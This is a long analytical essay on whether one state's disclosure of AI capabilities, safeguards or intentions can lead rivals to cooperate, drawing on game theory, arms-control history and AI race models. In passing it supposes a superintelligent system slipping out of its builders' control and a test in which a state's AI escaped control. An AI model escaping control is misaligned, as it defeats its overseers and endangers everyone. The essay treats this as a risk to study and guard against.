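# Can Transparency Turn International Competition into a Race to the Top?

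## The claim that one state's openness can change its rivals' behaviour

States that compete over a dangerous technology usually keep their work secret. Some writers on arms control have long argued that openness can be the better choice, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken up the argument. They claim that if a state shows what it can build, how it keeps the technology safe or what it plans to do with it, its rivals have more reason to cooperate and less reason to cut corners. They hope this will lead to a race to the top, in which each side becomes more careful or more open because its rivals have, instead of a race to the bottom, in which each side takes fewer precautions because it expects its rivals to do the same.

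Nuclear launch decisions are one example. Military AI shortens the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and a government that fears a faster enemy may consider letting a machine decide whether to launch. Several nations have recently given assurances against doing so. A rival that believes such an assurance has less need to automate its own launches and can give an assurance in return. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would refrain from automating launches. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

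An assurance of this kind is a disclosure, meaning information that a state, or a company under its jurisdiction, deliberately releases where rivals can see it. Transparency is a broader concept, the degree to which rivals can observe a state's capabilities, safeguards, plans and accidents, whether through disclosure, inspection or espionage. A satellite photograph of a new data centre adds to transparency even if the centre's owner disclosed nothing.

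### What a rival has to believe

The case for openness starts from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they arm in turn. This can happen even if no state wants a war. For example, one government might build missile defences because it fears attack. Its neighbour's missiles now deter less, so the neighbour builds more, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. AI makes the problem worse because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and assessments of what the systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

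Better information can help rivals avoid a race in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing wins if the rival holds back and avoids defeat if the rival races. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. In an assurance game, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a race, and which one occurs depends on what each player believes about the other.

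Disclosure can do little to change a rival's behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gains by racing even when it is certain that the other will hold back. In an assurance game, that certainty removes the motive for racing. Much of the dispute about openness is therefore about which game states are playing.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, is an assurance game. They grant advocates of racing that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that this same advantage makes building it dangerous. A rival might attack before the project succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. And the few people in charge of the system would hold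 the same advantage over their fellow citizens. A state that puts its survival first should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

One of their illustrations shows how a state's decision to build superintelligence can depend on what it believes about its rival. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, evidence about Chinese plans that lowered the 20 per cent to 5 would reverse the decision. Such evidence need not be perfect, because the worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint, the more doubt about its rival a state can tolerate.

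The weak point is the assumption about motives. A leader who thinks victory would be safe and worth having will act as if in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the real dangers. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he does not see the race as an assurance game. A year earlier, two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), had made the opposite case in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that the incentives favour racing only if the opponent also races, and that a state which refrains makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. A state that races because it thinks a race is inevitable may cause one. They admit some uncertainty about the incentives and take no position on what a state should do if it were certain its opponent would race regardless. Restraint can only reassure a rival that can see it, and disclosure can make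 it visible.

### Where the two phrases come from

The phrases "race to the bottom" and "race to the top" come from an argument over American company law. Companies in the United States can choose which state to incorporate in. William Cary, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote in 1974 that this choice had set off a "race for the bottom". He argued that states want the franchise taxes and the work for local lawyers that companies bring. Because managers decide where a company incorporates, states compete by giving managers more freedom at the expense of shareholders. Ralph Winter, then a law professor, replied in 1977 that managers also have to compete for investors' money, and that a company whose rules favour its managers too much will pay more for capital.

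Later scholars made this reply into a theory of a "race to the top". Ahdieh (2009), in *Trapped in a Metaphor*, points out that Winter's 1977 article made no such statement. Winter used the phrase in 1982, and by 1989 he would commit only to a "leisurely walk". Ahdieh argues that the metaphor conflates two competitions, one among states for company charters and one among managers for capital. In his view, only the competition for capital helps protect shareholders, since states will serve whatever managers want.

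In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described the best-known case of competition that raises standards, the "California effect", in which strict rules spread from a large market to the places that sell into it. Californians accounted for roughly one in eight dollars of American consumer spending in 2020, according to Arizona Public Radio (2022), and a manufacturer that must meet California's rules anyway may find it cheaper to build everything to them. German carmakers, which sold many of their cars in California and already had to meet its standards, asked for stricter European emission rules in the 1970s.

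Statistical tests of the idea disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa 2013) studied 129 countries over twenty years and found what looks like a race to the top in car-emission standards, among poor countries as well as rich ones. Saikawa attributes this to their efforts to stay competitive in export markets. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet 2002) examined the overall cost of American states' anti-pollution efforts between 1977 and 1994, and found that California had at most a minor influence on other states. The effect may be real for goods that cross borders but weak for everything else.

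In both origin stories, a third party raises standards because the competitors need its money. In one it is investors, and in the other a rich export market. A state building weapons has no such customer, so neither story has much to do with openness between enemies. They fit AI companies better, and writers on AI first applied the two phrases mostly to companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race to the bottom in which one company reduces its safety testing to deploy sooner and others follow. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions hardly change. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) finds the same pattern among governments, which drop safeguards for fear that a rival will otherwise dominate. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a security policy, because any lead it produces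 disappears within months.

The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition makes AI companies fix faults that annoy their customers, but argues that an "adoption problem" remains. Safety requires every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices, and pressure to improve does not guarantee that they all will. The problem is harder for states, since an unsafe laboratory in one country can endanger all the others.

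### What a state can disclose

Disclosures fall into four kinds, according to their subject.

- Capability disclosure concerns what a state can build. A developer that publishes test scores for a new AI model makes one.
- Safeguard disclosure concerns how a state keeps a technology safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which the American AI company provides for risk reports, outside review, and rules on publication and redaction, is an example.
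- Intention disclosure concerns what a state plans to do, as with the assurances on nuclear launches.
- Incident disclosure concerns what has gone wrong. In a minor case that *Don’t rely on a race to the top* recounts, the head of an AI company announced on a Sunday that it was working on fixes, some of them due the same day.

A single document can mix them. Anthropic's policy also contains a safety roadmap, which is closer to a statement of plans, and an appendix of commitments about competitors.

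### How openness could work, and how it could fail

A disclosure may correct a rival's exaggerated fears. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also think American talk of a race is premature, since China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a believable account of China's plans should calm Washington. But an honest disclosure may also reveal a close race. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, which would not reassure the leading country. Learning that a rival is ahead does not reliably make the laggard careful either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option.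 The size of the capability gap also matters, as does decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

Openness may also signal peaceful aims if a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating it. Such an act is called a costly signal. Letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory, for example, is much riskier for a state if the work there is not innocent. Katzke and Futerman class public statements among the weaker commitments, because a state that breaks its word risks little more than its credibility, and they think that no realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Part of the risk of openness comes from the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also expose a state to attack or copying. One objection to treating openness as a signal is that a determined deceiver can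 fake it by opening an innocent laboratory and hiding the one where the hostile work is done.

Openness can also reveal a shared danger that one side has not noticed. A state that publicly reports an accident, or a test in which its own system escaped control, gives its rival evidence about a risk the rival also runs. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, credits the Cuban Missile Crisis with driving home the threat of nuclear war to Cold War leaders, and he thinks today's great powers show little interest in arms control partly because nothing comparable has frightened them. He is less sure that smaller scares made governments much more open to arms control. In one of these, the Able Archer crisis of 1983, one side misread the other's military exercise as a sign of imminent attack.

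Disclosing that a system is dangerous may make a rival want it, since evidence that it could overwhelm an army frightens some governments and attracts others. How much this matters depends on what the rival already knows. Katzke and Futerman note that if a state's adversaries have not yet "woken up" to superintelligence, there is no race to win. A public announcement could then start one. They also doubt that a large project would stay secret for long, because the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union and anyone with satellites can watch a huge data centre being built. If the rival's spies have already learned of the project, disclosure gives away less than critics of disclosure fear.

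Finally, a disclosure can set a public standard for judging others. When one company or state publishes its safeguards, customers, voters and allies can ask why its rivals have not. Anthropic has tried this with governments as well as customers by posting *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, in which its chief executive spoke about its scaling policy. Of the four mechanisms, this one most resembles the California effect, and it should be strongest where the lagging company or state needs something from those judging it.

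A rival can also ignore the standard, and then the state or company that set it has to decide whether to keep following it alone. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Weisiger describes a worse possibility, in which the rival uses the standard to its own advantage. The more the United States stresses the importance of its crisis hotline with China, the more China can show resolve by not answering.

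### Talks, agreements and changed conduct

A rival may respond to a disclosure by coming to talks, signing an agreement or changing its conduct. People who argue for the power of openness often conflate these responses, but each needs its own evidence.

Talks show only that both sides are willing to meet. Weisiger notes that experts on arms control concentrate on how to make a deal enforceable, although the two governments must first be open to any deal. But a government that seems eager may convince the other side that it will make concessions in a separate dispute in exchange for arms control. American officials, for instance, would not want to secure an agreement by conceding something that helps Russia win in Ukraine.

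An agreement shows that the parties accepted a text, and texts differ in what they require. Abiri cites the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the AI safety summit of November 2023, as an example of high-level principles without binding commitments. Governments could therefore sign it without changing their behaviour.

The ultimate benefit claimed for openness is a change in rivals' conduct, which is the hardest of the three to observe. It usually requires verification, which means using inspections, sensors or records to check that a state's statements about its own conduct are true. It can also happen without talks or a treaty. California never negotiated with the German carmakers. In an assurance game, a rival that believes a disclosure may hold back without announcing it. That restraint would be a success for openness, but a historian could easily miss it.

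The opposite mistake, crediting a disclosure with a change it did not cause, is easier to make. Showing that a disclosure changed a rival's conduct requires knowing what the state disclosed, what it gave up by doing so, what the rival did next, and what else might explain the rival's behaviour. A government that closes a weapons programme a year after its enemy opened its laboratories may have done so because it believed what it saw there, or because it ran out of money.

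## When disclosure reassures a rival

If a government closes a weapons programme because it believes what it saw in its enemy's laboratories, it has changed its opinion of that enemy. A simple game shows how much that opinion has to change and what kind of disclosure could change it.

### How much trust restraint requires

Take two states that each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between restraint and racing. Each scores the possible outcomes like this:

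| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 4 | 1 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, because each state does best when both hold back. Let p be the probability that the rival will hold back. The average payoff is then 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for racing. The two are equal when p is 1/2, so restraint is better only if the rival is more likely to hold back than to race.

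The political scientist Robert Jervis made this game central to the study of the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he took it from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely if the payoffs to cooperating improve, the payoffs to cheating get worse, or each side becomes more confident that the other will cooperate. Disclosure mainly affects each side's confidence in the other.

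How confident a state must be that its rival will also hold back depends on the payoffs. Jervis thought fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If holding back alone would ruin a state, so that it scores −2 instead of 1, the required probability rises from 1/2 to 4/5. If the state could absorb the betrayal and still score 1.5, the required probability falls to 1/3. American officials disagreed about the size of this loss when they argued over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected one to be catastrophic.

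In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) give peace a payoff of 1 and mutual conflict a payoff of 0. The payoff from attacking a peaceful rival is g, and the loss from suffering such an attack is l. Peace is then a side's best choice only if it believes its rival will stay peaceful with probability at least l/(1 − g + l). If either side's mistrust is too high, both fight, even if both are in fact peaceful.

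Now suppose one state discloses something. Its rival initially thinks it is trustworthy with probability 0.3, which is too low for restraint. Trustworthy states make this kind of disclosure with probability 0.8, and hostile states with probability 0.2. Of every 100 states the rival might be facing, 30 are trustworthy and 24 of those disclose, while 70 are hostile and 14 of those disclose. By Bayes' rule, a state that discloses is trustworthy with probability 24/38, or about 0.63, and the rival now does better to hold back. If both kinds disclosed equally often, the rival would learn nothing and its estimate would stay at 0.3. Because trustworthy states usually disclose, the rival's estimate falls to about 0.10 if the state stays silent.

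How much disclosure reassures a rival depends on how much more often trustworthy states disclose than hostile ones. If they disclose four times as often, disclosure raises the rival's estimate of the probability that a state is trustworthy to at least 0.5 only if that estimate started at 0.2 or above. A rival that started at 0.1 would need a ratio of 9 to 1. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a trustworthy state will hold back. Such a state may race out of fear, so the first mover may need reassurance too.

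Changing the 3 in the table to 5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint still earns 1 + 3p, but racing now earns 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Racing earns 1 more whatever p is, so no disclosure about intentions can make restraint the better choice in a single encounter.

### Why a hostile state might not copy the signal

Disclosure can reassure a rival only if something makes hostile states disclose less often than trustworthy ones. Jervis looked at the weapons states buy. If defensive weapons can be visibly distinguished from offensive ones, a state that wants only to keep what it has can buy fortifications rather than long-range bombers. Peaceful states can then recognise each other. They also get warning of an attack, since an aggressor must first build offensive weapons, and a ban on those weapons becomes an obvious treaty to sign. Jervis thought such a difference would come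 close to abolishing the security dilemma, provided that defence is at least as strong as attack.

Governments do reason this way. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what the further weapons were for.

But many weapons serve both attack and defense. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield. Aggressors also want fortifications. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected forts on Germany's western border to change how central European countries behaved, because France would no longer be able to come to their aid. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a survey of the field, reports that some scholars doubt whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones,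 or whether they try to when they make policy.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd found a way for states to signal peaceful aims that does not depend on sorting weapons. His central result, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain why trustworthy states should be more willing. When they cooperate, both kinds of state risk the same loss if a rival betrays them, but only a hostile state also gives up the gains from betraying the rival, so it always sacrifices more.

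Kydd's model has two rounds, and the stakes in the first can be larger or smaller than in the second. A trustworthy state has the assurance payoffs, while a hostile one prefers exploiting its rival to cooperating with it. Yoder and Haynes subtract 2 from each payoff in the table above for a trustworthy state, then swap the top two for a hostile state. The initial level of trust is t, which is below one half, and α is the weight of the first round relative to the second. A hostile state that cooperates in the first round to lull its rival gives up α now for an expected gain of 2t later, so bluffing leaves it worse off once α exceeds 2t. A trustworthy state that cooperates accepts an expected loss of α(1 − 2t) now for the same later gain, so it will cooperate as long as α is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t).

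Between these limits only trustworthy states cooperate, so their cooperation is a fully credible signal. With trust at 0.3, the first round must matter between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the second. Some range always exists, so Kydd could write that peaceful states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But with trust at 0.1, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. A state facing a very suspicious rival therefore has to begin with small steps and has little room for error in choosing their size.

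Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, reply that such a range rarely exists in practice. They think a signal is usually either too dangerous for a peaceful state to send or easy enough for a hostile one to fake. Yoder and Haynes consider this view incoherent as a theory of rational states. It may describe real people better, since players in their laboratory cooperated less than Kydd's model predicts.

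The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical version of small steps in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One state announces a modest concession in advance, invites its rival to respond, and carries out the concession on schedule whether or not the rival has responded. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state resists, having kept enough force to do so. The announcement makes it harder for the rival to dismiss the step as an accident or a budget cut.

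GRIT fits Jervis's advice to break one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side loses much from a single betrayal. Kydd's lower limit implies that these concessions can be too small, because a rival learns very little from a concession that a hostile state could make at almost no loss to itself. Researchers have tested GRIT in laboratories, and others have debated whether Gorbachev's unilateral steps worked for the reasons Osgood gave.

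Words alone can sometimes reassure a rival. In Baliga and Sjöström's (2004) model in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, nearly every state would rather nobody acquired new weapons, but a few will arm whatever happens. Fear of those few makes nervous states arm, their arming frightens slightly calmer ones, and under some conditions an arms race becomes certain. Yet if the states that always arm are rare enough, talks that require no sacrifice from anyone can bring the chance of a race close to zero. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a state can reassure others by keeping up a cooperative public account of its policy. Earlier work had assumed that hostile states could do the same without any burden, which would make such talk worthless. That assumption fails if hiding a hostile policy is burdensome, as the paper's title suggests.

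All these calculations assume that people weigh evidence the same way whatever they already believe. *Price of Peace* (2020) describes two survey experiments on how Americans responded to signals about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people who had least needed reassurance changed their minds the most. The officials a first mover most needs to convince may therefore be the least likely to interpret its disclosure as Bayes' rule prescribes.

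### What monitoring adds

Reassurance fails in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but rivals usually meet more than once. Suppose they indefinitely repeat the version in which a cheat gets 5. Each holds back until it detects cheating, then races forever. If detection takes k rounds, a state that cheats gets 5 a round for k rounds and 2 a round afterwards, instead of the 4 a round it would get by continuing to hold back.

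A state compares the two streams using its discount factor d, the weight it gives to a payoff one round later. The weighted average payoff is 4 for honesty and 5(1 − dᵏ) + 2dᵏ, or 5 − 3dᵏ, for cheating. Honesty is therefore at least as good as cheating when dᵏ is at least 1/3.

| Rounds before detection (k) | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
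| 10 | 0.90 |

A state with a discount factor of 0.9 stays honest if cheating takes ten rounds to detect, but not if it takes eleven. With a discount factor of 0.5, it stays honest only if its rival detects cheating after one round. Disclosure that speeds up detection, such as opening a site or sharing sensor data, can therefore produce restraint where a statement of good intentions could not. It cannot help if the cheating state wins outright before anyone notices, because no later rounds remain in which to punish it. Jervis also observed that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee a rival's future aims. But inspection can warn of danger, which makes restraint safer now.

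The calculation assumes that nobody mistakes restraint for cheating. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) study what happens when states do make this mistake, using a repeated assurance game where some states may be hostile. They find that public misperceptions, which both sides know about, eventually give way to cooperation, but private ones lead to conflict. If a state knows its rival saw a false alarm, it can understand the hostile response and wait for it to pass. Otherwise, it sees the response as unprovoked aggression and retaliates.

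Americans mostly saw Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. Kydd had concluded that few conflicts occur between two peaceful states, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when states interact repeatedly, such conflicts can remain common even as misperceptions become extremely rare. Their result gives states a reason to disclose what they think they saw their rivals do, as well as facts about themselves.

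### When openness makes matters worse

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord challenged the hopeful view that disclosure reassures rivals in a 1999 article on seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four led to war. According to *Too Much Information*, a summary of the study in The Wilson Quarterly, transparency often made the crisis worse, and in one case secrecy seems to have helped ease tensions.

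They attribute this to noise in the available information. In 1967 President Nasser of Egypt could follow Israel's domestic quarrels in the press, which focused on the more belligerent statements. He also saw a divided public and concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis. There was so much information that he could find support for whatever he already believed. In 1898 Britain and France came close to war over the Upper Nile while newspapers in both countries played down conciliatory statements. Policymakers escaped the pressure partly by continuing to communicate in secret, and France finally accepted a humiliating defeat.

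The finding depends on a broad definition of transparency. Comor (2002), in *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency*, quotes a definition by Finel and Lord that covers information about a government's preferences and intentions as well as its capabilities, whether it comes from a free press or official disclosure. By Bayes' rule, belligerent headlines that appear as often in peaceful countries as in hostile ones should not change a rival's estimate, but a biased reader can still quote them. The choice of cases is a weakness, because a study of crises cannot count the disputes that openness kept from becoming crises. The evidence applies to open political systems under stress, and less to deliberate, checkable disclosure in calmer times.

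Disclosure can also be dangerous when the rival understands it perfectly. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may have built advanced weapons. Inspectors could establish the truth cheaply and without error. The big power might be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it expects little resistance. If inspectors reveal that the small power is unarmed, the opportunist attacks. The small power foresees this and has a strong reason to arm before the inspectors come, since visible weapons would deter the opportunist. If there are no inspections, doubt already provides some deterrence and hidden weapons are useful only for fighting off an attack, so the small power may decide not to pay for them. Saddam Hussein refused to remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons because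 he thought removing it would embolden his enemies.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the big power cannot commit to not attacking a rival that has shown it is unarmed. The second is that the small power might be a "crazy" type that could pass weapons to terrorists, and that this possibility frightens the big power enough that revealed weapons could provoke an attack. Without the second assumption, an armed state would show its weapons, everyone would take silence to mean weakness, and the ambiguity would disappear. If weapons cost so much that the small power would not build them even under inspection, the usual case for openness holds. Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model contains no opportunists, so showing weakness there is harmless.

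In a later book, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency*, Lord similarly warned that information about military capabilities may reveal vulnerability and encourage the strong to attack the weak. Secrecy can also protect a state from two enemies that would attack for opposite reasons. In Patrick Hummel's *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, one adversary would attack a weak country and another would strike first at a country that was growing strong. Whether the country does best by hiding its strength depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

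Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008) explains why states may hide their arms even though secrecy can lead to war. In their model, rivals arm in secret before they bargain. If one state were sure how strong its rival would be, the rival could secretly build fewer weapons and still get the terms due to a well-armed state. Each state therefore keeps its rival unsure of its strength, and this uncertainty sometimes leads to war. The argument depends on states being able to hide what they build.

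In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, published in September 2026, Sorokin and Winter study two sides that each decide how far to escalate before giving way, while the risk of disaster grows. Each side's gain from winning is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum, where backing down safely is worth 1. With a maximum of 2, the chance of a peaceful end is 0.67 if each side knows only its average gain and 0.79 if each knows its own gain exactly. With a maximum of 10, the chance rises from 0.29 to 0.53. Peace becomes more likely because a side that learns that victory is worth little gives way sooner, and the crisis ends when either side gives way. These figures show the effect of each side learning about its own gain, so they are not evidence that disclosure to a rival calms a crisis.

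In this model, each side privately learns more about its own interests, and its rival learns nothing directly from this. The two sides' gains are also independent of each other. When the sides start out equally well informed, a small improvement in only one side's knowledge still helps, but half as much as improving both. When they start out unequally informed, improving only one side's knowledge can make disaster more likely. The paper gives governments a reason to work out what a dispute is worth to them before they escalate, which is different from disclosing that value to a rival.

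### What a first mover needs

Before disclosing first, a state should consider its rival's payoffs. If the rival prefers mutual restraint, information about the state's intentions may be enough. If the rival would rather win, disclosure has to come with continuing checks that expose cheating quickly, and the rival has to care enough about later rounds to fear retaliation. If the state cannot tell which kind of rival it faces, monitoring is the safer choice because it is useful against both.

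The state that moves first then has to choose a step large enough that a hostile state in its position would be unwilling to take it, but small enough that it could survive if its rival took advantage. Resilient states can therefore open up more easily, while a state that one betrayal would destroy may have no safe first step large enough to persuade anyone. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. By the same logic, a strong state can encourage a weak rival to open up by making that rival less vulnerable, or by binding itself not to exploit what it learns.

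The rival also has to notice the step and understand that it is deliberate. A government that announces restraint while its ministers threaten war in the newspapers gives the rival conflicting evidence of its intentions. The government also should not appear desperate for a reply. Jervis warned, as Weisiger does about arms talks, that a state that seems to have no choice but to cooperate invites its rival to demand more.

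What a state discloses matters as much as when it does so. Evidence that a state has no plan to attack can calm a frightened rival, but the same inspection may also reveal that the state cannot defend itself, which can tempt an opportunistic rival to attack.

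## When disclosure makes a technology race safer or more dangerous

In a technology race, evidence of strength can be as dangerous as evidence of weakness, because two states that discover they are nearly level may both skip precautions to get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI and concluded that disaster becomes more likely as the competing teams learn more about each other's capabilities, or even about their own. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extended the model to international races in which luck also matters, and found that openness about capabilities makes some of these races safer.

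### A race in which precautions cost speed

Each of two states has a capability x, which reflects its resources and skill, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. If it wins, the technology works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − η, where η is its enmity toward the rival. If η is 0, the state does not care who wins, and if η is 1, it considers the rival's safe victory no better than a disaster. Enmity can be high because the two states are old enemies, or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been competing with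 Britain instead of Germany.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the state with the better performance always wins. Suppose both states know that the leader is ahead by Δ in capability, and the leader chooses safety s. If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect to gain (1 − η)s. If it overtakes by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, it can expect to gain roughly s − Δ. Overtaking is better for the laggard when s − Δ > (1 − η)s, or equivalently when s > Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/η or 1, whichever is smaller.

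With an enmity of 0.9, a known gap of 0.09 leaves the leader with a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A gap of 0.45 gives a 50 per cent chance. With a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader can take every precaution, because the laggard could catch up only by being reckless.

Suppose each state knows only its own capability. It chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), capped at 1. Strong states are careful because they expect to win and can give up part of their advantage to take precautions. Two states with capabilities of 2.5 and 2.45 would both be perfectly safe. If they learned that the gap between them was only 0.05, the leader's safety would fall to about 0.06 and disaster would be almost certain. But if the capabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, learning the gap would cut the leader's risk of disaster from 50 per cent to zero.

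Whether openness helps on average depends on how often states turn out to be close in capability. The next table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to show the chance of disaster when two states' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range.

| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Neither state knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
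| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0 to 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 0 to 3 | 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

A state that does not know its own strength cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it, so it cuts fewer. Armstrong and colleagues think AI researchers were in roughly this position in 2013, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Governments can hardly choose to stay that ignorant, so the relevant comparison for disclosure is between the last two columns.

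Openness is slightly safer at high enmity and clearly safer at moderate enmity when the range of capabilities is narrow, but it roughly doubles the risk when the range is wide. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 3, states that know only their own capability run a risk only when both capabilities fall below 1.9, which happens in 40 per cent of races. If they know both capabilities, the leader runs a risk whenever the gap is below 0.9, which happens in 51 per cent of races, and the average risk in those races is more than half. The narrow-range results show that, even without luck, the claim that information increases danger is too broad. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge an exception where capability matters little and enmity is low.

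At an enmity of 0.9, the risks with and without openness are equal when the top of the range is about 1.44. A condition in the August 2023 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues implies 2.84 instead. That figure cannot be right, because when the top of the range is 2, the formulas already give a risk of 38 per cent with openness and 30 per cent without it.

Openness is more dangerous when there are more competitors. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 3, the chance of disaster when everyone knows everything rises from 27 per cent with two states to 51 per cent with five, because the leader has to worry about the nearest of four rivals. A disclosure that persuades other states to enter a race could therefore do more harm than its effect on the original rival suggests.

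### How much luck matters

In real research the more capable team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore make a state's chance of winning depend on both its lead in performance and a parameter m, called decisiveness. A state with performance kᵢ beats a rival with performance kⱼ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))). A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 2, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 88 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent, which matches the earlier model, where the better performer always wins.

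Luck matters most in close races. Cutting corners is worth the danger only if it substantially raises a state's chance of winning, and it raises that chance less when luck plays a larger part. Two states that know they are exactly level each choose a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1, where η is enmity and a lower m means more luck. With an enmity of 0.9, they take every precaution if m is 2, but their safety falls to 0.37 if m is 6 and 0.11 if m is 20.

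At m = 6 and a known gap of 0.09, the chance of disaster is 62 per cent when luck affects who wins, compared with 90 per cent when the better performer always wins. With a gap of 0.45, the chance is still about 49 per cent. At the larger gap, the leader takes more care than it would without luck, but the less careful laggard sometimes wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the three information cases for capabilities from 0 to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. When m is low, states take almost no risks in any of the cases. As m rises, the race becomes more dangerous in all three, and at first it is most dangerous when each state knows only its own capability. At about m = 6, the risk in that case and the risk when states are open about their capabilities are both a little over 40 per cent. Above that point, openness is the riskiest case.

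That crossover is specific to those parameters. At 1.44, openness and secrecy are equally dangerous in a race without luck, so the disadvantage of openness above m = 6 must eventually disappear as m keeps rising. With a wider range of capabilities, the disadvantage would remain. No one has measured m for a real technology, so policymakers can't use 6 as a threshold. Openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. This general result is more robust, and the peer-reviewed version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), keeps it.

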